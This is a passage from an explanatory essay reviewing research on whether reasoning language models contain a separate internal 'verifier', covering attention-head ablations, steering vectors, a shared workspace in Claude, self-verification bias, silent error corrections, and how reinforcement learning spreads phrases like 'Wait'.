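Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads. They gave it five worked examples so it would write in the same regular format. They had to switch off 351 heads, about 18% of the total, compared with 0.5% in the small model.

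Even then, the model usually corrected itself. It labelled a correct solution as wrong, then wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Disabling the heads had affected the first verdict, but the model could still reach the right one another way. Writing out the equation may have let later tokens make the comparison again. The intervention again targeted the moment of the verdict, so heads that were off for the first verdict may have been available for the second.

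The researchers had damaged the first check, and the model detected the error when it returned to the same sum. This is a more ordinary explanation for "Wait" than a new voice, though a judge looking for perspectives would probably count one there.

The result also limits what we can infer about DeepSeek-R1 from the small model. Training on one puzzle may have concentrated a widely distributed ability in a few heads. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B already used the larger group of heads that attend to the target, but switching off the three special heads had a weaker effect on it. Also, in most reasoning tasks the prompt contains no answer to compare with. For example, DeepSeek-R1 has to use knowledge of chemistry to determine that a starting material is not a benzene compound. Lee and colleagues can only speculate that such checks end in a similar part of activation space.

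### Directions for backtracking, examples and doubt

Even if proposing and checking use the same attention heads and neurons, they could correspond to different directions in the residual stream. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) derived such directions from the traces of three small models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These directions come from passages in which the model was already reasoning, whereas persona vectors come from prompts to play a role.

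The researchers had GPT-4o label passages in the models' answers to 500 tasks. For each behaviour, such as backtracking, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages and subtracted the average over the whole dataset to get a direction. They included the token just before each passage, because the change of course may begin before the model writes "Wait". They chose the layer where they estimated that adding the direction would most affect the next token.

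They then added or subtracted each direction while the models worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking direction made the models abandon their approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. The directions for uncertainty and for testing examples affected those behaviours in a similar way. These interventions are evidence that the directions influence how the models reason.

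Most of the directions compared were fairly distinct, but those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped moderately. The overlap makes sense if a model often expresses doubt before changing its approach. The comparison leaves out example testing, the behaviour closest to checking a hypothesis.

The directions do not have separate locations in the network. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 12 was best for every behaviour. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, layer 29 was best for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and layer 24 for adding knowledge. We would expect separate directions at the same depth if one network can work in several ways, and they do not require separate machinery.

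The labels also do not separate proposing from checking. In one published trace, the riddle asks what has cities but no houses, and the answer is a map. GPT-4o labelled "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly" as testing an example, although the sentence contains both a proposal and its rejection. It labelled "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that \*displays\* cities" as backtracking, although this proposal leads to the answer. The "backtracking" direction may therefore represent proposing as much as checking.

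Showing that checking is separable would require suppressing a direction for checking and measuring the quality of the model's proposals. Venhoff and colleagues measured only how often the labelled behaviours occur. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that backtracks less still has equally good ideas, or has fewer because it used "Wait, perhaps" to introduce them.

### Neurons that specialise by subject

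Large language models develop specialised neurons without anyone designing them to. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, the physical world, and other people's feelings and beliefs. In humans, different brain networks support these four kinds of thinking.

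For every task, they wrote pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to getting the right one:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ measures how sensitive the model's preference between the two answers is to that neuron. A neuron has a large attribution only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on it. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 on the original problem, an activation of 1 on the alternative, and a gradient of 0.5 has an attribution of 1.

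Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. The researchers then intervened. They replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative problem, and measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks:

| Source of the disabled neurons | Fall on tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
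|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

When the physical-reasoning neurons were disabled, a model still wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. When the language neurons were disabled, it mostly reasoned correctly but made grammatical errors. So a network can lose one ability and keep another, even though the two sets of neurons are largely in the same layers and process the same text.

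These results make a specialised checking process more plausible, but the division Han and colleagues found is by subject matter. Proposing 40 × 14 ÷ 20 and checking that it equals 28 are both arithmetic, so we would expect them to use many of the same neurons. The study did not compare proposing with checking, and its models had no reasoning training and answered the questions without a long trace.

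Disabling the social-reasoning neurons could test the "society of thought" more directly. If a model solves a number puzzle by simulating a discussion among people, disabling these neurons should affect its reasoning about numbers. In the six models, disabling them had only a small effect on other kinds of tasks, but those tasks involved no written debate.

#### Modules built on purpose

Some designers build modules into a network. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) split the layers of a pretrained language model into four expert modules, modelled on brain networks for functions such as language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained the model in stages so that each module would specialise. The abstract reports that removing a module substantially reduces performance, which is evidence from intervention.

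The designers of this model know where its modules begin and end, whereas any boundary around a "verifier" in DeepSeek-R1 has to be inferred from behaviour, and different methods may give different boundaries. But a test may fail to identify even a module that was designed for the ability being tested. AlKhamissi and colleagues used tests from neuroscience to look for specialised units. The language test pointed to the language module and a test of demanding thought pointed mainly to the logic module, but a test of reasoning about other minds did not pick out the social module. They suspect that the dataset for that test was too small.

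The designers divided the modules by kind of thinking, similar to the division Han and colleagues observed, rather than into proposers and checkers. A logic module could help both to propose a proof and to find the gap in it. To build and test a separate verifier this way, the designers would have to train one module on checking and another on proposing, then remove each in turn.

### A shared workspace

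Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that specialised processes in Anthropic's Claude models exchange results through a shared workspace. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that the other processes can read.

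To look for something similar in Claude, they searched for internal representations of words that the model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the current token and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

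Averaging over token positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context and leaves a general tendency to make the model say certain words. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation and then running the model's usual output step on the result gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

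The researchers tested the J-space by swapping words in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the word "spider" appears in the J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

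The same representation can serve several processes. Swapping the model's representation of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across 16 questions of this sort, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. So different processes do share representations, but inconsistently, and the swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

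#### Checks inside and outside the workspace

Not everything Claude computes passes through the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

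After the intervention, the model could still continue the text and detect the French sentence, which is a simple kind of check. A model can therefore detect that something is wrong without using the workspace representation it needs to name the language. This is evidence against a single "verifier" that does all the checking. Some checks seem automatic, while others may need the workspace because they combine facts that the model doesn't usually bring together.

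A second experiment shows how information can move between the two. Claude can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters. While it did this, the count did not appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the count, number words appeared there, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count was present in the model in both cases but became generally available only when the question required it.

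Suppressing the most active contents of the J-space has broader effects. The model still writes fluently and makes many simple inferences, but it struggles with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic's summary says it interacts normally but loses "higher-order cognitive functions". Removing the J-space would probably harm any proposal or objection that depends on several steps of silent reasoning, so it isn't a verifier that researchers can remove while leaving an ideator intact.

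#### Neither a committee nor an undivided stream

In Claude, many processes can use the information in the workspace within the same forward pass, before the model has written a word, whereas committee members each know things that the others don't until someone speaks. The processes are also much simpler than people. One may look up a capital city and another may find a rhyme, and neither needs a temperament or a view of the whole problem. Gurnee and colleagues add that a language model has no obviously separable input processors like those in the workspace theory of the brain.

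A network with one context and one residual stream can still contain processes that use different information. The phrase "one continuous computation" can therefore also mislead if it suggests that everything in the network is equally available to everything else. The model used the character count to place line breaks but couldn't report it, and most of the network's activity lies outside the J-space. This fits the shared-modes reading better than either extreme.

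Most of the evidence for the workspace comes from interventions, which makes it stronger than a list of words that happen to appear. But the Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss a complicated objection. Most of the experiments use short prompts rather than long reasoning traces, and none of those described above compares proposing with checking. Anthropic also studied its own models. It revised its report partly in response to several rounds of questions exchanged between one of the researchers and the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), but that exchange was not a replication.

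One observation comes close to detecting an objection before the model writes it. When the researchers wrote the beginning of Claude's reply so that Claude seemed to be acting against its own preferences, the word "BUT" appeared in the J-space. They interpret this as the Assistant monitoring its own behaviour, since later training had given the J-space the Assistant's point of view. On this interpretation, the objection comes from the same Assistant whose reply it interrupts, not from a second character.

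## Whether the check is independent of the proposal

A check is most useful when it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the proposal. Suppose that a solver gets 30 of 100 problems wrong and a checker then examines every answer. A checker that misses 20% of the errors leaves 6 wrong answers undetected. A checker that shares the solver's blind spots and misses 80% leaves 24. The number of undetected errors is

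$$U = N e m,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $e$ is the solver's error rate and $m$ is the share of the solver's errors that the checker misses. This ignores false alarms, in which the checker rejects a right answer.

A poor checker that misses most errors from any source will have a high $m$ even if it doesn't share the solver's blind spots. To measure dependence, a researcher has to compare the checker's miss rate on the solver's errors with its miss rate on similar errors from another source. If the check is independent of the proposal, the two rates should be about equal.

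A separate verifier agent with its own information should come close to this. On the shared-modes reading, we would expect the same network to repeat many of its mistakes when it checks. It could still catch some, because checking can be a different calculation from proposing, as with the attention heads that compare a Countdown result with the target. The label reading has no implication for $m$, but under it we would expect many sentences in the "verifier's" voice to check nothing.

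If the check depends strongly on the proposal, that would therefore be evidence against a verifier with its own information, but weak dependence would not be much evidence for one, because a single network can carry out two different calculations.

### Errors that a model accepts from itself

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, directly compares how models judge their own wrong answers with how they judge other models' wrong answers. Six models answered the questions, and then each model, in a fresh context, judged wrong answers from all six. The prompt did not reveal which model had written the answer. The analysis adjusted for how often each model accepts answers in general and how easy each model's errors are to accept.

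All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) For example, a checker that misses 20% of other models' errors has odds of 0.25 of missing one. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 0.58, which means it would miss 37% of its own errors. Multiplying by 8.53 gives a miss rate of 68%. In the opening example, this checker would leave between 11 and 20 of its own errors undetected instead of 6.

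The checker started afresh each time, so the dependence cannot come from a shared context. It presumably comes from the weights, although a model might also recognise and favour its own style. A check inside a reasoning trace uses the same weights and also has access to everything the model stored while making the proposal, so it has at least one more way to repeat the error.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that the 12 models it tested leaned towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. The more similar two models' solutions tended to be, the more often one accepted the other's errors. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker in a different family.

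Different models often make different errors, which helps to explain this result. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question many times. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Such errors were hard to detect from the internal states of the model that made them, but adding a second model's internal states improved detection considerably.

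#### The same error in someone else's words

A model might also miss an error because the error appears in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by presenting one error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same words stood at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued from there. If it corrects the user but not itself, it has the knowledge to correct the error and fails to use it. Tsui calculates the blind spot as

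$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

It is 0 if the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. In reasoning models it was small or even negative. The table compares two models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with related models that did not have this training:

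| Type of error | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 83% | 49% | 46% | 11% |
| Faulty step in school mathematics | 97% | 13% | 69% | −3% |
| Real model error in harder mathematics | 89% | 0.5% | 32% | −5% |

So reasoning models, whose traces contain the supposed verifier, mostly correct an error in their own reply about as often as one in the user's message. This doesn't establish that the checker is independent, because the model under test did not make the errors. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote the faulty steps in school mathematics. The experiment measures whether a model treats text differently because it appears in its own turn, not whether the checker misses the errors that the model itself tends to make.

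Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which would be one to three of the 24 undetected errors in the opening example. They missed the rest both in their own output and in the user's message. Some of those errors may have been beyond the models' knowledge, but we would also expect this result if the blind spots were in the weights.

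Tsui's experiment on two small models without reasoning training bears on whether an objection is a change of speaker. Tsui computed the difference between a model's activations for an error in its own reply and for the same error in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards those for the user's message made the model correct more of the errors in its own reply. With a very strong shift, the Llama model sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its earlier words were someone else's message.

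Adding "Wait" after the error also made the models correct themselves, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the 14 models. But in the two models Tsui examined internally, "Wait" produced almost no movement along the direction for whose turn it is. The word therefore seems to prompt a correction without making the model treat its earlier text as another speaker's. Tsui did not repeat this measurement in a reasoning model.

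### How often a second look changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much checking achieves in ordinary traces. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer. Human raters reviewed 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first answer as reflection and examined whether the next answer was the same.

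Reflection kept the existing answer in more than 90% of cases. For most models, it corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of cases. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Many of the first answers behind these figures were already right, and a good checker would confirm those. The share of wrong answers that reflection repairs is more informative, and an experiment with Qwen3-8B allows a rough estimate of it. When Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop the reasoning at the first answer, average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when the model continued. Continuing therefore lowered the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, so reflection repaired about a fifth of the errors on balance.

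This is very close to the opening example's checker, which misses 80%. But the experiment measures the errors that remain, and these may include some that the model suspected but couldn't correct. The detector also makes mistakes. Still, the result shows that later objections have some effect.

The study also leaves out all objections made before the first complete answer. In the chemistry trace, the "critical verifier" objects to individual steps of the synthesis long before the model counts any hydrogen atoms. Such objections could keep errors out of the first answer, but Kang and colleagues would count that as a good first try.

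This difference in definition may also explain an apparent conflict with the "society of thought" study. Kim and colleagues found more conversational behaviour on harder problems, whereas Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier ones. On hard problems, the models took longer to reach a first answer and reasoned less after it, so more of the conversational behaviour may have occurred during the first attempt.

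#### Reversals in the middle of a trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied reversals at any point in a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They then had GPT-4o identify the traces in which the model abandons one strategy for another. Only 6.31% of more than a million traces contained such a shift. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain about three conflicts of perspective each by Kim and colleagues' count, which suggests that most objections do not lead to a new strategy.

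Traces with a shift were usually less accurate:

| Model and task | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 54.3% | 20.4% |

A model may shift strategy because its current attempt is already failing, so the table does not show that shifts do harm. For the smallest model on mathematics, the 18-point gap shrinks to about 8 points when the analysis compares traces on the same problem. More than half of the gap therefore arises because shifts are more common on problems the model tends to get wrong. The advantage in crosswords is also no longer statistically significant in that analysis. The DeepSeek-R1 row is the least certain, because the paper gives two incompatible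 figures for how often that model shifts on these problems, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with an independent verifier that intervenes when the solver goes wrong. Such a verifier would also intervene mostly on hard problems, but it should then raise accuracy on them. The comparison on the same problem suggests the opposite, at least for small models. A fairer test would take traces in which the model is about to change strategy and compare the outcomes when it does and when the experimenter prevents it.

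Models can change their answer without writing out a debate. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason through internal vectors and write no intermediate text. The researchers recorded which of several answer options the model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, it favoured one option for at least three steps and later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher when the model switched than when it didn't.

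In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option whose meaning was closest to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model seems to be correcting a superficial first guess. As with the written traces, we can't tell from this comparison whether switching caused the difference in accuracy. But a model can propose an answer and reject it without any dialogue that a judge could divide into voices.

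### Inserted errors and silent corrections

If a model can change its answer without writing anything, it might also correct a written error without pointing it out. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models often do this. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a reasoning trace containing an arithmetic mistake, then let a reasoning model continue it. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, here called R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B.

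In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The opening inserted into the reasoning trace gives 3 + 4 as 6. R1-32B continues from this, calculates that 10 eggs are left and ends the trace with the conclusion that Janet earns $20. In the final answer, the model correctly writes that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs are left and that she earns $18. Neither the trace nor the final answer mentions the error.

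On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three R1 models ended between 55% and 77% of their traces with a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer. They corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases, whereas Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the R1 models gave the right answer after a trace that ended with a wrong conclusion in 41% to 58% of cases.

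Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers, since the problems are public. To test this, they had GPT-5 change the numbers, names and settings. The R1 models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases, so memorisation cannot be the main explanation.

The models might also ignore the faulty trace and solve the problem again from the question. The researchers therefore masked the question before the model wrote its answer, leaving only the trace. The first two columns of figures below give the share of all traces with an inserted error in which a wrong conclusion preceded a right answer:

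| Model | Inserted error, question visible | Inserted error, question masked | Own error in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 55% | 41% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 62% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 67% | 9% |

Masking the question lowered the rates, but most of the recoveries remained, so the model doesn't need the question for those. The control doesn't rule out a fresh calculation, however, because the faulty trace still contains the numbers. In the masked egg problem, the trace still includes the three eggs Janet uses for breakfast and the four she uses for muffins, so the model can add them again.

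#### The model's own errors

The last column of the table covers ordinary traces, without an inserted error, and is calculated from figures that Phan and colleagues report for the same problems. In R1-14B, for instance, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 7.3% of all traces, and in 0.5% of all traces it did so but the final answer was still right. The model therefore recovered from about 7% of its own wrong conclusions, compared with at least 77% when GPT-5 had supplied the mistake.

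We would expect this pattern if the proposal and the check share blind spots. The model easily corrects a mistake it would not have made, such as 3 + 4 = 6, but whatever led to its own mistake is usually still there when it writes the answer.

But the two kinds of error also differ in difficulty. The inserted errors are simple arithmetic slips, while the model's own errors on school problems may come from misunderstanding the question, which is harder to repair. Matching the errors for difficulty, for instance by inserting one R1 model's natural errors into another's traces, would show how much of the gap depends on which model made them.

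#### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for the silent correction in the model's activations by comparing two runs on each problem. Both runs ended in the right answer, but one had an inserted error and a silent recovery, while the other had correct reasoning throughout. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted the mean for the error-free runs from the mean for the recovered runs. They call the result the critique vector.

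A probe could distinguish the two kinds of run almost perfectly, but it might only have detected that one trace contained a faulty sum. The researchers so trained another probe to separate recoveries from failures when both traces contained an error. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen recovery above a randomly chosen failure, was between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K. Guessing would give 0.5. The activations therefore differ according to whether the model recovers, even when both traces contain an error.

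But the researchers measured these activations while the model was writing the answer. In a recovered run, the answer contains "3 + 4 = 7" and everything that follows from it. The average includes activations from this text, so the probe may detect the correction itself. Its success does not show that the model represented the error before starting to correct it.

The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding the critique vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Steering with this vector also affected how well the models found errors in solutions written by others. Steering with the model's vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so the critique vector does more than add a negative word.

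The vector helped much less on ordinary competition problems. With it added, R1-32B solved one more of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on such problems come more from missing knowledge than from failed checks. That is plausible, and it means that making a model more inclined to criticise does not give it the independent information it would need to avoid these errors.

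### What the model represents before it objects

Whether a model's objection to its own answer is a second opinion depends partly on when the information that the answer is wrong first appears in the model. If it first appears when the model writes "But", a process that has just examined the answer might have produced the objection. If it appears earlier, the objection may only express what the model already represented.

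In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for information about whether an answer is correct in the activations of six reasoning models. They split each trace wherever the model began a new line of reasoning with words such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". A judge model extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the true one. The researchers then trained a probe on the final-layer activations at the last token of each piece to predict whether its answer was right.

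The probe reads that token's activations before the model writes the objection, because each piece ends where the next "wait" or "alternatively" begins. On problems from the same dataset, every probe had an AUC above 0.7. For the largest model based on Qwen, the AUC exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. A linear probe was often enough. A probe on a related model without reasoning training did much worse.

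Some information about whether an answer is correct is available before the model gives it. On MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues used a probe on R1-8B to predict from earlier paragraphs whether the next answer would be correct. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% accurate at its best, near the end. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers on this dataset were right, so always guessing "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUC of 0.84 at the end of a piece is better evidence, because always guessing "right" doesn't improve it.

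A probe may also succeed by recognising hard problems, on which wrong answers are common. Comparing right and wrong answers within a single trace would rule this out. The probes also often failed on kinds of problems they were not trained on. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on school mathematics had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it does not detect a general signal of correctness.

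The model does not make full use of this information. When the researchers stopped R1-8B as soon as the probe's confidence was high enough, it used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model had been rechecking answers that its activations already indicated were probably right.

So some sentences in the verifier's voice add little. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found a similar split by tracking when the probability of the final answer jumps. Some uses of "wait" come before the jump and lead the model to reconsider, while others come after it and introduce a restatement or a double-check. A judge that treats every "wait" as a sign of a new perspective would miss this difference.

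The model's internal state before it writes "wait" also influences whether it objects and how it reasons next. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of features that make the word more or less likely. Changing these features led to different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling knowledge, expressing doubt or double-checking.

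Together, the two kinds of result suggest that a signal of error builds up in the activations and then triggers an objection such as "wait", but neither study tests that link. The features that promote "wait" may, for example, respond to the end of a calculation whether or not it was right.

### A critic who shares the solver's information

An objection that only expresses information already in the rest of the network is not a full second opinion. But shared information alone doesn't show that the proposal and the objection come from one agent, since human critics also share information with the people they criticise and are still separate people. A referee reads the same manuscript as its author, may have learned from the same textbooks, and sometimes writes down a doubt that the author already had. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* points out that people also tend to trust solutions that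 resemble their own reasoning, so a human critic's errors depend on the author's as well.

Separate agents can share information, as a paper's author and its referee do. But the referee also knows things the author does not, and keeps private notes the author cannot see. The supposed verifier in a reasoning trace has no private notes, and the evidence so far does not show that it uses knowledge unavailable to the solver. Models catch few of their own errors and do noticeably better on errors from elsewhere, which fits a network that can work in different ways with largely the same information.

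A dependent check can still be useful. Even the checker that misses 80% finds 6 of the 30 errors. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each mathematics problem again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider," accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was largest on the problems where the model's next-word predictions were least certain.

The same experiment shows why false alarms matter. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers, but it also made about 23% of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rose only because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, the solver in the opening example would correct 7 of its 30 errors and make 16 of its 70 right answers wrong. The larger models that Kang and colleagues studied had less of this problem, since reflection left all of them slightly more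 accurate.

Writing the objection down can help the model correct an error, because the whole network can then process the written words. Tsui found that DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, recovered from errors in its own reply in 56.7% of cases. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the rate rose to 90.2%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%. The word contains no information about the problem, so the model must already have had what it needed to correct most of these errors.

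## How training produces the dialogue style

Reasoning training teaches a model to write words such as "Wait" without an experimenter adding them. Kim and colleagues trained small models to see how the habit arises and whether examples written as dialogue speed it up.

### A reward for the answer alone

Their first experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no training in following instructions. The model practised on Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target from a few given numbers. Each attempt earned a reward of

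$$R = 0.9 \times \text{Accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{Format}.$$

Accuracy is 1 if the equation is correct and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and a single answer inside the required tags. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and a right one earns 1. The reward does not depend on whether the model asks questions, disagrees or changes course.

During training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model made four attempts at each problem. The algorithm then made the tokens in better-than-expected attempts slightly more likely and the tokens in worse-than-expected ones slightly less likely.

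A simplified example shows how this can spread a habit that the reward ignores. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts include a second check, and that these succeed 30% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. If the model learns to imitate only its successful attempts, the share with a check becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.25.$$

A second round raises the share to 50%, and a third to 75%. A habit that starts at 0% stays at 0%. PPO follows this pattern less exactly, because changing the weights for one kind of text also affects others, and new combinations of habits can appear.

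Training can reinforce wording in the same way. If successful checks tend to begin with "Wait", the word becomes more common even if it doesn't contribute to their success.

Training also rewards the trace as a whole. A passage that a judge would assign to a "verifier" gets no separate reward for catching an error, so this training doesn't favour a verifier with its own aims. It could still favour a division of labour, since a trace that both proposes and checks may succeed more often.

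### What changed over 250 steps

Kim and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 new puzzles after every ten steps of training. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% by step 250. Question-answering increased first, followed by perspective shifts and conflicts of perspective, while reconciliation barely increased. Perspective shifts began to decline after about step 160, when the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

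Kim and colleagues take the lack of reconciliation as a sign that the approaches compete instead of combining. But two failed sums in Countdown usually can't be combined into a solution, so we would expect the same lack of reconciliation from a single solver who tries one sum after another.

Part of the increase in the other behaviours may come from longer traces. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared finished models, but don't describe doing so for these curves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had earlier trained the same model on the same puzzle, also with PPO for 250 steps. The model's responses became much longer around step 30, just as its accuracy began to rise.

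Later in that run, the model stopped commenting on its own attempts. At first it wrote sentences such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but towards the end it just tried one solution after another until it found the right one. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, since it stopped at the right answer, but a judge looking for a verifier in the text would have found much less evidence of one.

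#### Two personas at step 120

Kim and colleagues published one trace from step 40 and one from step 120 to illustrate the change in style. The earlier trace lists expressions mechanically, and several of them use numbers that are not in the puzzle. In the later trace, the judge model identified two perspectives: a diligent calculator and an evaluator who considers whether the puzzle has a solution.

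The task at step 120 is to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The calculator tries eight calculations. Between attempts, the evaluator writes remarks such as "It seems like we need to rethink our approach" and "Again, no luck". It finally suggests the puzzle may be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 is a solution.

The evaluator's remarks have little visible effect on the search. The eight attempts contain only four different sums. The second, fourth and sixth all equal 37, and the third, fifth and seventh all equal 163, although the model miscalculates one as 164. Right after the remark about rethinking the approach, the model repeats a sum it has already rejected. It never tries multiplication, which the solution above requires. This single failed trace can't represent the whole run, but Kim and colleagues chose it to illustrate the two personas.

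The paper also describes the personas as more distinct than its annotation suggests. The main text mentions an exploratory thinker high in openness and extraversion. The annotation gives the evaluator 3.5 out of 5 for openness and 2.0 for extraversion, and both personas have the same neuroticism score.

Kim and colleagues treat the word "we" in this trace as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group. But people often write "we" in mathematics when they work alone. The single-voice examples in the researchers' next experiment also contain "we", as in "we can express m and n as 8a and 8b".

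### Dialogue and monologue as starting points

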